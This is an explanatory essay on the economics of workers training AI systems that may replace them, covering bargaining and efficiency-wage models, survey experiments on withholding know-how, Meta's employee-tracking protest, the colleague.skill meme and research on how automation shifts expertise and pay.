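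The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes the expert more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI could extend human judgement and make new tasks possible, and that companies underuse this potential. Suppose a tool can produce 60 without the assessor but raises her output from 100 to 180, perhaps because she can now investigate organised fraud that used to take too long. Her wage rises to 0.5 × (180 − 60) = 60. If the tool raises her output only to 140, her wage falls to 40. Her wage rises when the tool adds more to her output than it can produce without her.

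### The threat of automation

Employers could threaten to replace workers with machines long before machines could learn from them. *Robots or Workers* (2020), by Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models how that threat affects wages across the US economy. In the model, workers and firms spend time and money searching for each other, and a firm that fails to fill a vacancy can pay a fixed cost to automate the job. "Robots" means any technology that substitutes for labour. The option to automate makes an unfilled vacancy more valuable to the firm, so it can hold out for a lower wage.

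The option to automate also encourages firms to create jobs, because they can automate the work if nobody suitable applies. Some of the extra positions go to people, so in the model automation holds down wages but raises total employment. Cullen and colleagues fix the number of positions, so their model can't produce this effect. An insurer might hire more assessors if having a copy led it to open more claims offices, but each assessor would still be bargaining with an employer that could use the copy instead.

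The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimates how much this matters. The share of income going to workers in US businesses outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 56% in 2018. Leduc and Liu fitted their model to data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018, then reran it with automation held at its long-run average. In that simulation, labour's share ended at 59.5%, so automation accounts for about half of the fall. This estimate is only as reliable as the model's account of how wages respond to the threat of automation, because Leduc and Liu did not observe employers making threats in wage negotiations.

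Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, apply the idea to booms and recessions. The threat of automation grows in booms, when automating a job is most profitable. Competition among employers would normally win workers large raises at such times, but the growing threat holds their wages back. This may help explain why unemployment and vacancies swing so much more than wages do.

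Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, provides more direct evidence by combining a large US household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered wages even where firms hadn't adopted the technology. It also reduced the extra pay that people earn for experience in an occupation, which is close to the premium at stake for an expert. The effect on wages was larger in labour markets with more union members, whereas Byambasuren found that robots increased employers' power where unions were weaker. These findings may both hold, because strong unions may win workers higher pay in the first place, leaving more for the threat of automation to reduce. The loss is also larger for workers with more bargaining weight in Cullen and colleagues' formula.

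There are signs of a similar pattern with AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, based on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The analysis found that wages were growing more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, while employment in them had not changed. Apollo's Slok concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI through slower pay growth instead of layoffs. This could have happened because employers had a better fallback, but also because AI had made the work easier, so that more people could do it, or because demand for these occupations had weakened for other reasons. The data don't show which employers had trained AI on their workers' records.

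### When AI learns from everyone who works

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) uses a job-search model similar to Leduc and Liu's, except that its AI, unlike their robots, learns from the people it might replace. The AI improves as it learns from everyone who has a job, and it deteriorates as errors build up. It makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more frequent chances to replace them. When a chance comes, the firm and the worker renegotiate her wage. If they can't agree on one, the AI takes over and she becomes unemployed.

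Workers in this model don't choose how much to reveal, so nobody withholds anything. What one worker teaches improves AI for every firm, as it would if they all used the same vendor. The economy can end up in one of three situations:

- AI never takes off, because it deteriorates faster than it learns.
- AI improves up to a limit and replaces many workers. Those who still have jobs are more productive and earn more, but unemployment is higher.
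- AI improves without limit. Firms keep their workers and use the threat of replacement to renegotiate wages. Employment rises slightly, while workers receive a smaller share of income.

The third outcome is closest to Cullen and colleagues' result, in which people keep their jobs and firms take more of what they produce. But when Wang and Wong set the model's parameters to match US data, they got the second outcome. Output per worker rose by 366% and employment fell by 23%, with about half of that fall occurring in the first five years.

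These numbers depend heavily on two parameters. AI stops improving when what it learns from workers just offsets its errors, so in the second outcome the share of people with jobs settles at:

employment = error rate ÷ learning rate = 0.462 ÷ 0.632 = 73%

Wang and Wong set their learning rate at 0.001, a common value for the machine-learning setting of the same name. That setting controls how far a model moves at each step of training, but it doesn't measure how much an AI system learns from an hour of somebody's work. They also give a range of 0.0001 to 0.01. At the low end, AI would never take off and employment would stay at its pre-AI level of 95%, while at the high end the same formula would leave about 7% of people with jobs. The model is useful for showing how learning, wages and employment might affect one another, but the 23% figure is not a reliable forecast.

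Its account of wages over time depends less on those numbers. A new employee knows that the firm may one day threaten to replace her, which it cannot do when it first hires her. She can therefore bargain for a higher starting wage to make up for the lower one she expects later. If workers had all the bargaining power, a new employee would earn more than she produced until the first renegotiation and less afterward.

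## Why the expert may earn more while the system is learning

In Wang and Wong's model, the higher starting wage makes up for what a worker will lose later. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, find that a firm may have to pay a worker so much while she trains an AI system that she ends up better off than if the system had never existed, even though it replaces her. Cullen and colleagues study the wage after the copy exists, when the firm can fall back on it. Gans and Landry study the earlier period, when the firm needs her to work well but good work hastens her replacement.

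### A job worth keeping

Gans and Landry start from a theory that the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. An employer often can't see whether someone is working hard. It can dismiss anyone it catches shirking, but that is no threat to people who could do just as well elsewhere. The employer therefore pays them more than they could get in another job, so that they have something to lose. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage. The theory suits expert work fairly well, because an insurer might take months to discover that an assessor was approving claims without reading them.

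This example uses invented numbers with Gans and Landry's assumptions. A worker produces 1 unit of value a year. Working properly takes effort that she would give up 0.2 a year to avoid. If she shirks, she makes no effort and produces nothing, and the firm catches her at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average. Unemployment is worth zero to her, and she and the firm both discount the future at 5% a year.

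Shirking saves her 0.2 a year but exposes her to the risk of dismissal. She will work only if her expected loss from dismissal is at least as large as that saving, so her job has to be worth 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 more to her than unemployment. The firm therefore pays her 0.22 a year, which covers her effort and leaves 0.02. Receiving 0.02 a year for as long as she likes, discounted at 5%, is worth 0.4, which is her rent over the whole life of the job.

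### When good work ends the job

Now suppose the firm installs an AI system that learns from her work and will eventually take over her job. If she works properly, training finishes at a rate of 0.25 a year, so it takes four years on average. If she shirks, the system has nothing to learn from.

She can now lose her job by working as well as by shirking. Shirking still carries a risk of 0.5 a year, but working carries a risk of 0.25, so shirking adds only 0.25. The threat of dismissal is half as strong as before, and the job has to be worth twice as much to keep her working. In general:

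value of the job = c ÷ (λ − τ)

wage = c + (r + τ) × value of the job

Here c is the cost of effort, λ the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, τ the rate at which training finishes, and r the discount rate. In the example, the job is worth 0.2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.8, and the wage is 0.2 + (0.05 + 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.44. Both are double what they were without AI.

Part of the raise only compensates her for her job ending sooner. A wage of 0.32 would be enough to do that, because it would keep the value of the job at 0.4. The other 0.12 is a real gain, which she gets because her own work hastens the end of her job.

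A call-centre agent whose employer trains one system on thousands of workers would probably not get that part. The system will be ready at about the same time whether she works or shirks, so shirking again adds the full 0.5 to her risk of losing her job. By the same reasoning, she would earn 0.32 and be no better off than without AI. Gans and Landry's model has a single worker, so its result applies best to an expert whose know-how nobody else can supply.

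The firm in the model also sets her pay when it hires her. An employer that installs recording software halfway through an expert's contract doesn't have to offer her a raise. But if Gans and Landry are right, the old wage of 0.22 will no longer be enough to keep her working.

### How fast the firm can train

A worker can also keep doing her job well while preventing the system from learning. Gans and Landry call this obstruction. She might leave out the context when she diagnoses a problem, leave exceptions unlabelled, or deal with customers through channels the firm doesn't record. The firm still gets its usual output. In Cullen and colleagues' model, by contrast, workers can't withhold know-how without producing less.

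Obstructing and cooperating take the same effort, and the expert can lose her job either way, so she chooses whichever is likely to let her keep it longer. Suppose the firm catches obstruction at a rate of 0.15 a year, or after nearly seven years on average. If training takes four years, she will obstruct. A higher wage doesn't help, because it gives her more reason to avoid being caught but also more reason to protect her job from the AI. A firm that pays only wages therefore has to keep the training rate at or below 0.15 a year, which is the obstruction limit.

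In the model, experts never obstruct training, because the firm keeps it slow enough that they have no reason to. A company may therefore see no obstruction and still be training its AI slowly to avoid it. This limit on training speed also gives the company a reason to watch its experts more closely, even when it is happy with their work.

Faster training also gets more expensive. Suppose that the finished system will do the worker's job forever at no cost, which makes it worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 to the firm. The firm's profit, discounted over all future years, then depends on the speed of training as follows:

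| Training rate per year | Average time to finish | Wage | Value of the job to the worker | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.22 | 0.40 | 15.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.28 | 0.50 | 18.17 |
| 0.225 | 4.4 years | 0.40 | 0.73 | 18.55 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.44 | 0.80 | 18.53 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 1.10 | 2.00 | 17.56 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 years | 2.20 | 4.00 | 15.60 |

The firm's profit is highest at a training rate of 0.225 a year, or an average of 4.4 years to train the system. Faster training creates more total value, but the worker's rent rises by more than that increase, so profit falls. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit. A firm that could train the system in four years loses almost nothing by taking slightly longer, but a firm that could do it in six months would also make the most profit by taking 4.4 years. Training in an average of two years or less (a rate of 0.5 or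 above) is impossible, because no wage is high enough to stop the worker from shirking.

Experts had reasons to teach slowly before they trained AI systems. In a 2017 model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, a novice with no money pays an expert for training by working for her, and can leave with whatever he has learned. The expert spreads out the teaching to give him a reason to stay. An AI system can't leave to work for itself, but the expert gets no payment from it either, and the firm owns what it learns.

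AI may also reduce what experts earn from teaching, because it can do the menial work that juniors do in exchange for training. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo find that apprenticeships are certain to stay at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person using AI is worth more than about 2.72 times what AI produces alone. If AI alone did $50,000 of legal work a year, that threshold would be about $136,000 for a trained lawyer using it. The length of training is one factor in this profit, according to Kellogg Insight (2026). Junior lawyers who start on more advanced work bring in more money at first, but they also finish their training sooner, so the firm has less time to profit from it.

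### Jobs that AI creates or destroys without doing them

In Gans and Landry's model, AI can create a job that would not otherwise exist. Suppose a worker would produce 0.21 a year, but the firm would have to pay her 0.22 to keep her from shirking. Without AI, the firm doesn't hire her. Now suppose the firm has a system that learns slowly, with a 5% chance of being finished in each year she works. The wage rises to 0.24, but a finished system would be worth 0.21 ÷ 0.05 = 4.2, so a 5% chance of finishing it is worth another 0.21 a year. Hiring her is therefore worth 0.42 a year to the firm before wages. It pays her more than she produces because she is also helping to build the system.

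AI can also eliminate a job that it never learns to do. In the earlier example of the worker who produces 1 a year, a learning rate of 0.45 pushes her wage up to 2.20. If the finished system is worth only 2, perhaps because the firm expects it to be out of date soon, a year of her work brings in 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.90. The firm won't pay 2.20 for that, so it hires nobody and the system doesn't learn the job.

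AI can destroy jobs in this way only if the firm can't switch the learning off, or can't convince the worker that it has. Otherwise the firm could go back to paying her 0.22. Most firms could at least slow the learning down, so AI probably destroys jobs in this way less often than it creates them.

### A bonus for finishing

All these results assume that the firm pays only wages. Suppose it also promises the worker a bonus of 0.4 when the system is ready, the same as her rent without AI. She then loses a job worth 0.4 and receives 0.4 in cash, so she no longer minds if training finishes. She gains nothing from shirking or obstruction, the wage falls back to 0.22, and the firm can train the system as fast as the technology allows.

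The bonus also removes her gain. She has 0.8 with wages alone but 0.4 with the bonus, the same as before AI. With a bonus of 0.2, she would have 0.6. An expert who negotiates a payment for completing the system should therefore check how it would affect her salary in the meantime.

Such a bonus is hard to promise credibly, because it falls due just when the firm stops needing her. Gans and Landry point out that the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. It could say that her colleagues' records completed it, or that the system still isn't good enough. A contract could set a target, such as the 80% agreement that Bridgewater's investors wanted before they would trust a model. But if the firm runs the test, it can choose cases that keep the score below the target. An outside evaluator might solve this, at least for tasks with clear answers.

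If firms can make the promise credible, Gans and Landry predict fast training, payments on completion, and wages during training no higher than without AI. Higher wages during training would be a sign that firms could not make the promise credible.

### Training one's own twin

The worker in Gans and Landry's model trains a system because her employer asks her to. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) instead models a worker who chooses how much to train an AI twin of herself. The twin helps her do her job, but her manager can also use it without her. The manager sees how much she has trained it before deciding what to pay her.

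The manager can't see how hard she works, only whether the result is good or bad, and so pays her only for good results. Let π0 be the chance of a good result from the twin alone, π1 the chance when she works with it, and c the cost of her effort. Effort raises the chance by π1 − π0, so the manager has to pay c ÷ (π1 − π0) for a good result to make the effort worthwhile. Her surplus, meaning her expected pay minus the cost of her effort, is:

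surplus = c × π0 ÷ (π1 − π0)

This is also what she could expect to earn by doing nothing and letting the twin work. If the twin improves, the manager has to leave her with more, because otherwise she would stop making an effort. Some invented numbers show which improvements help her:

| | Twin alone (π0) | Worker and twin (π1) | Cost of effort | Her surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 80% | 10 | 6.0 |
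| Twin gets much better alone | 50% | 85% | 10 | 14.3 |
| Twin gets better only with her help | 30% | 90% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Twin saves her half the effort | 30% | 80% | 5 | 3.0 |

The expert gains most from a twin that works well without her, provided she keeps her job. Suppose a good result is worth 60 more to the manager than a bad one. If the twin alone has a 50% chance of a good result, her work adds 35 percentage points, worth 0.35 × 60 = 21. Her expected pay is 24.3, so the manager uses the twin alone. If she stopped training when the twin reached 46% alone and 84% with her, she would keep her job and a surplus of 12.1. If a good result were worth 100 more, she could train the twin to 50% and still be worth employing. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that the danger of being replaced is greatest in low-stakes work, such as making pictures for a blog, and smaller in surgery, where even a slightly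 worse robot could do serious harm.

They describe tasks by two properties. Verifiability is how easily a non-expert can judge the quality of the output. If a manager can do this, the twin is more useful without the worker, so they represent high verifiability as faster improvement in π0 than in π1. Editability is how easily the expert can correct the output, and they represent it as a fall in her effort. The worker therefore has the most reason to train her twin when the output is easy to verify and hard to edit. They put art and software maintenance in this category.

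Verifiability may not always work this way. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that a banking analyst is more likely to improve an AI system if the bank still needs her to vouch for its valuations. That is plausible, but her work is hard for others to verify, and their own formula then gives her no reason to train the system. She may care more about keeping her job than about how much she earns above the cost of her effort.

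Short-sighted workers train their twins too much. In a two-period version of the model, the manager sets this year's pay before the worker decides how much to train her twin. Every improvement makes a good result more likely or her work easier, and her pay for a good result can't fall until next year. A worker who thinks only about this year therefore trains the twin as far as she can. If it becomes good enough that the manager would rather use it without her, she loses her job in the second year. According to Wu and Sundararajan, this danger is greatest where training brings the largest immediate gains. The manager can also notice when the twin is good enough for her to stop making an effort.

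Customers, products and markets change, so the twin may get worse without the expert until the manager has to hire her again. Wu and Sundararajan expect a cycle in which the firm employs her for a while to retrain the twin, uses it alone until its quality has dropped, and then rehires her.

### Before and after the system has learned

The same person can get the raise in Gans and Landry's model and later the wage cut in Cullen and colleagues'. Gans and Landry say that wages may rise while a system learns and fall afterwards for the workers who remain. The firm needs the expert's cooperation to train the system, but can then use the system without it.

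Whether an expert gains overall depends on how long the training lasts and how long she works afterwards. Suppose an assessor earns 50 a year before training, 65 a year during four years of training, and 20 a year once the AI copy of her judgement is ready. She is 60 ahead when training ends but then loses 30 a year, so her gain is gone after two more years. An assessor who retires within six years of the start of training would not lose overall. One with twenty years left to work would lose heavily, unless she could move to an employer that had no copy.

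The worker's pay during training also depends on what she expects afterwards. In Gans and Landry's model, she ends up with nothing when training finishes, so the firm has to pay her a lot to speed it up. If she expected to keep a job she still valued, that job would work like a completion bonus, and the firm could offer a smaller raise. Her pay during training should therefore rise most where she expects the worst afterwards. This argument is theoretical, and testing it would take records of pay before, during and after training.

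### The leverage of experts

In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, Sarah O'Connor argues that many workers are in a stronger position than they realise. She points out that AI learned to program partly because programmers had published huge amounts of code and advice online, whereas in many other jobs the necessary knowledge is still in employees' heads. Frederick Winslow Taylor could send managers with stopwatches to record how factory workers did their jobs, but O'Connor says an employer that wants to train an AI on expert judgement needs its employees' consent and active collaboration. She expects people with this kind of knowledge to have "a lot more leverage in the next few years", and reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use it.

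She is right about labels and explanations, which an expert has to provide deliberately, but less so about recordings of ordinary work, which a company can collect without asking. An expert's bargaining power also depends on how many others have the same knowledge, though assessors who could each train the copy equally well might still be paid for training it if they bargained together.

One of O'Connor's examples is Ford, which brought back veteran engineers because its automated quality systems weren't working well enough. She says the engineers were there to train the machines, although many people saw their return as a victory of humans over machines. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Ford had hired 350 veterans over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers, to train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. Revell (2026), in *Ford rehires experienced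 engineers after AI misses the mark*, puts the number at about 300 and credits them with helping Ford to the top of the 2026 JD Power Initial Quality Study, a ranking of new cars.

Ford's account of what went wrong supports O'Connor's argument. Charles Poon, a vice president at Ford, said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, Poon said some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Ford then had to hire people with that kind of knowledge.

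This shows that Ford needed the engineers, but not that they earned more as a result. The company hired hundreds of people from several places, so it may not have depended on any one of them. Their position could also weaken as they train the tools and the junior staff. How quickly that happens will depend partly on how often new designs bring problems that neither the tools nor the junior staff have handled before.

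## How workers respond when asked to hand over what they know

Ford could recruit engineers who were willing to train its tools. A company that wants to learn from its existing staff may find them less willing, especially once they understand how it will use the records. The most careful studies are experiments with paid online survey respondents. Reactions inside companies are harder to study, but they include a staff protest at Meta and a Chinese software joke that many office workers found uncomfortably realistic.

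### Turning down ten dollars

For the March 2026 version of *Labor as Capital*, Cullen and colleagues recruited 971 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, a randomly chosen half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left out the training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Among those who had learned about the training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The group that had learned about the training was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

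With nearly 500 people in each group, a gap of 16 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The people who refused also gave up real money, which makes their choice better evidence than a statement about what they would do. Still, a quarter of those who had not seen the video about training also refused, and most of those who had seen it took the $10.

The researchers say workers refuse in order to protect their future bargaining position, but that may be only part of the explanation. In their own theory, withholding answers helps a worker only if it makes the AI worse, and one person's answers among nearly a thousand would hardly do that. Someone who cared only about future earnings should therefore have taken the money. Some of those who refused may have disliked a company using their answers, wanted to support other survey-takers, or overestimated how much their own data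 mattered.

The September 2025 draft reports an earlier experiment in which the video about training had a much smaller effect on a similar choice. Cullen and colleagues asked participants for permission to use that day's answers for AI development. The great majority agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%. The training examples in the 2025 script are customer service calls, expense reports and consultants' slides. The 2026 video also mentioned survey answers, which may be why people who saw it were more reluctant to sell theirs.

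The 2025 participants also said what they would charge for a 100-minute survey meant to train an AI model of their preferences. People who had learned about the training asked for $13 (25%) more than the others. When the researchers warned that they might buy somebody else's answers if the price was too high, the difference shrank to $4. These estimates are too imprecise to rely on, though the pattern is what one would expect if people realise they are easy to replace.

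The draft's clearer effects are on what people said they would do in their main jobs. The researchers built an index of unwillingness to share know-how, which covered recorded demonstrations, detailed documentation, extra monitoring, and work-related material in private messages and AI prompts. The index was 35% higher among those who had learned about the training. But refusing in an anonymous survey has no consequences, and an employee who says she would refuse to document her work may well document it when her manager asks.

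The 2026 survey also found that 91% of full-time US workers could name at least one way to limit what their employer records about their work. Gans and Landry report that workers most often chose communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation. The share who actually withhold information is probably far lower than 91%.

Survey-taking is a useful test of attitudes to work because companies already build AI models that imitate survey respondents, so the participants were deciding whether to help train a competitor. But surveys were a side job for them, nobody they knew would find out what they decided, and refusing cost them a single $10 payment. An office worker might lose a promotion by refusing, or might not be able to refuse at all, because employers often collect data without asking. In an OECD survey cited in the 2025 draft, 75% of US firms said they gathered data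 on workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms said workers could not opt out.

### Recording at Meta

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted to build AI agents that could do work tasks on their own. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, also took occasional snapshots of their screens, Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that week. In a memo quoted in Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program*, the company invited staff to help the models get better "simply by doing their daily work".

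Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. But it was also cutting about 10% of its workforce, and many employees believed they were training systems to replace them. In May, staff distributed pamphlets and promoted a petition, citing the US law that protects workers who organise for better conditions. More than 1,600 employees eventually signed the petition, which called on Meta to cancel the program or make it optional. In Britain, a group of employees began a union drive.

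Meta explained the tracking by saying that agents meant to use computers need "real examples of how people actually use them", and it mentioned mouse movements, buttons and dropdown menus (News Times, *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training*, 2026).

Some employees had already resisted on their own by ignoring the pop-ups asking for permission or disabling the software, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology news site The Information. Others complained that the software slowed down their computers.

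On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff in a memo that they could now pause the company's mouse-tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026) attributes the change to weeks of angry opposition from staff. Three weeks later, Meta temporarily paused the whole program after making private employee data available to all its staff, Stephens (2026) reported in *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak*.

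The protest won employees some control over the recording, but the recording stopped completely only after the leak. A half-hour pause is enough to keep a private message out of the data, but a model can still learn to use a menu from what is recorded during the rest of the day.

Meta's statement also describes a skill much more common than expert judgement. Thousands of employees can show a model how to click through a menu, so none of them could have held up the training by refusing alone. A petition made more sense, because a large enough group might have been able to. But keystrokes and screen snapshots can also reveal how a senior engineer tracks down a fault, which may be why Meta's explanation did little to reassure people who feared for their jobs.

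### colleague.skill

colleague.skill, a program for copying colleagues, began as a spoof and went viral on Chinese social media in April 2026. In *Colleague Skill*, a report for the South China Morning Post, Jiang describes it as a meme among young workers anxious about their jobs. It supposedly offered the skills of Steve Jobs and the Buddha as well as those of ordinary office staff. The news site ForkLog lists shifting blame onto others and writing code among its abilities.

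People soon made their own versions. In a China Daily opinion article, *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option*, Liu (2026) mentions an "ex skill" for recreating a former romantic partner. *Humans Distilled* (The World of Chinese, 2026) describes the jokes and new office slang as a way for workers to cope with an uncertain future.

Some employers were asking staff for similar material, though the joke's popularity is poor evidence of this. Chen (2026), in *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles*, an article for MIT Technology Review, reports that some tech workers said their bosses were encouraging them to document their workflows. The bosses wanted to automate particular tasks with agent tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. The company in Shandong went further and built a copy of a departing employee.

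A more serious allegation is that employers had staff write down how they made decisions and then fired them. ForkLog says such reports were circulating when colleague.skill appeared, and that management called the practice "process optimization". These reports are weaker evidence than what workers themselves told MIT Technology Review, and neither source shows how common the practice is.

The idea began as a joke about colleagues, but it has also moved into research and is close to something a company could use. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* cites a 2026 paper on COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a system that builds skill files from people's workplace materials.

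Some workers responded with tools meant to make their knowledge harder to copy. On 3 April, a blogger announced an "anti-distillation" skill, which rewrites a person's archived documents so that an AI system can learn less from them. Her reason was that nobody wants to become a skill file and then lose their job. The tool may have been as much a protest as a defence. It was popular, but showing that it works would require training a model on the rewritten documents and finding that it did the job worse than one trained on the originals. A colleague who takes over the work is also likely to learn less from the rewritten documents.

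### Whether withholding works

There is little direct evidence that withholding knowledge protects workers' pay. Experiments so far have measured only whether people choose to share. Researchers would need to follow people who held back and similar people who did not, then compare how well AI models copied each group's judgement and what each group earned afterwards.

The survey's 41% refusal rate suggests that workers who refuse individually will rarely stop a large employer. Suppose an insurer needs full records from only one of several equally good assessors, and each refuses independently at that rate. With one assessor, the insurer has a 41% chance of getting nothing. With three, the chance that all of them refuse is about 7%, and with ten it is roughly 1 in 7,500. Real assessors might agree among themselves to refuse, which would make a complete refusal much more likely, and a good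 copy of their judgement might need records from several of them.

Older research on knowledge hiding is about people who deliberately keep something from a colleague who has asked for it. Matej Černe and colleagues found in 2014 that employees who hid knowledge became less creative, because their colleagues stopped sharing with them. Ekelhart and colleagues report that more recent work links knowledge hiding to insecurity about AI and the threat of automation. That supports the idea that people hold back when they feel threatened, but keeping something from a colleague is different from keeping it out of a company's records. A colleague may notice and retaliate, which an AI assistant won't do, though it may be less helpful to someone who has taught it little about her work.

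Withholding also comes too late for anything the company has already used. An employer can usually delete a document if it knows where all the copies are, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is much harder. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that retraining the model without that person's data is expensive, and that methods for making it forget can damage its other abilities and are hard to verify. An assessor who starts holding back after twenty years can therefore protect mainly what she learns from then on. That newer knowledge could still be valuable if fraudsters keep changing their methods, because the old records would gradually become less useful.

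Employers can also try to make sharing more attractive. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, eight of the 30 people deciding whether to let AI systems reuse their knowledge brought up job protection when describing the safeguards they wanted. One asked for formal commitments that the company would not use automated systems to replace people. Others already saw a benefit in sharing, including one who was happy to contribute because their AI tools at work drew on what other people had contributed.

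A trial at a large consulting firm is testing whether rewards make employees more willing to share what they know. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a plan to invite about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Only half the teams will learn that creators can receive recognition, better promotion prospects, and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The researchers will compare how many people in each group sign up and how much time and information they put into their agents.

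The firm also tells some employees that it may combine similar agents and share the credit, and tells the rest that their agents will compete. Employees can make their decision depend on how many similar colleagues take part. This will help test the prediction that people share more when their colleagues do.

The trial is due to run until July 2027, and its registration contains no results. The researchers expect 500 to 1,000 responses, only 10–20% of those invited, and the people most worried about being copied may be the least likely to respond. The planned outcomes don't include later pay, so even a large effect on sign-ups would not show whether the people who refused were better off.

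### Who can withhold

Nearly everyone in the 2026 survey could think of something to keep from their employer, but withholding knowledge is much easier in some jobs than in others. Whenever a call-centre agent helps a customer, she produces a recording of how she did it. A claims assessor can withhold more, as long as the insurer doesn't record her telephone calls.

Most workers have some know-how stored in places their employer doesn't control. In the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues, 59% said they had information relevant to their work in private emails or chats, and 60% had some in the history of a personal AI account. But 70% believed their employer monitored their communications, 35% reported audio recording, and 26% reported screen recording. The participants probably had more freedom than most employees to decide what to write down, since 72% managed somebody. If the 2026 participants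 were similar, the 91% figure may be too high for the workforce as a whole.

Professional duties also limit withholding. A doctor could leave her reasoning out of a patient's notes, but the next doctor may need it to treat the patient safely. Moving a conversation to a private account can break an employer's confidentiality rules, so an employee who does it takes a risk that the anonymous survey-takers did not.

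People who work through an AI assistant may have the least room to hold back. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a customer-support worker whose assistant drafts an unsuitable reply. She replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company can then use her correction in several ways:

1. It logs the draft and her replacement, with a record of who wrote each.
2. A quality team approves her reply as an example for the assistant to look up in similar cases.
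3. The two replies become a training pair, which shows a model that hers is the better one.
4. The company trains an add-on to the model with such pairs and builds it into the next version of the assistant.

She has done nothing beyond her normal job. To avoid teaching the assistant, she would have to send the customer a bad answer or stop using the software. Without the software she could be slower than her colleagues, and in some workplaces all the work arrives through it.

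A worker also has to know her records are valuable before she can decide to withhold them. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues asked what kind of data would be most useful for building an AI system in customer service and in medical diagnosis. Only 17% of respondents chose examples from expert workers for both. Many more people have probably learned the value of such examples since then from the publicity around Meta and colleague.skill.

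## What happens to pay when expertise becomes easier to obtain

A claims assessor who keeps her best methods out of the files can still lose her wage premium if a tool lets other people do her job. Her pay then depends on how many people in the labour market could replace her, as well as on what her employer could do without her. Most of the evidence on this comes from older technologies or from AI in general. The best-known study of a tool that learned from a company's top workers is about customer support.

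### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States did similar work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against records and worked out prices. Computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs, but the two groups fared very differently:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
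| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and come from Autor and Thompson (2025). *Expertise* attributes the difference to the tasks that computers left for people to do. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, so accounting clerks spent more of their time on problems that required training. Scanners and stock-control software took over tracking and pricing, which had been the inventory clerks' hardest work, and left them mainly counting and stocking shelves.

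In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must be able to do every task in her occupation that machines can't, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. Suppose a job has three tasks that need expertise of 10, 40 and 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 1,000 workers are spread evenly over that scale. Only 200 can do the job. If a machine takes over the hardest task, 600 can do the job, and competition among them pushes pay down. If the machine takes over the two easier tasks instead, still only 200 qualify, but each can spend all her time on the task that few others can do.

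Autor and Thompson argue that the expertise required of accounting clerks also rose. As the remaining work became more specialised, fewer people qualified for it, so the number of clerks fell. They acknowledge that the number may also have fallen because each clerk now gets through more work and employers need only so much bookkeeping.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored each task by its vocabulary, assuming that expert tasks need rare, specialised words to describe them. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have lower pay and more workers by the end of the period, while those that lost simple tasks tended to have higher pay and fewer workers. *Beyond Job Displacement*, their plainer account of the research, reports that wages were 18% higher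 for each rise in expertise of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely occupations differ.

The words used to describe a task are a rough guide to how much tacit knowledge it requires. For example, "Decide whether a claim looks honest" contains no rare words, but an assessor may need twenty years to learn to do it well.

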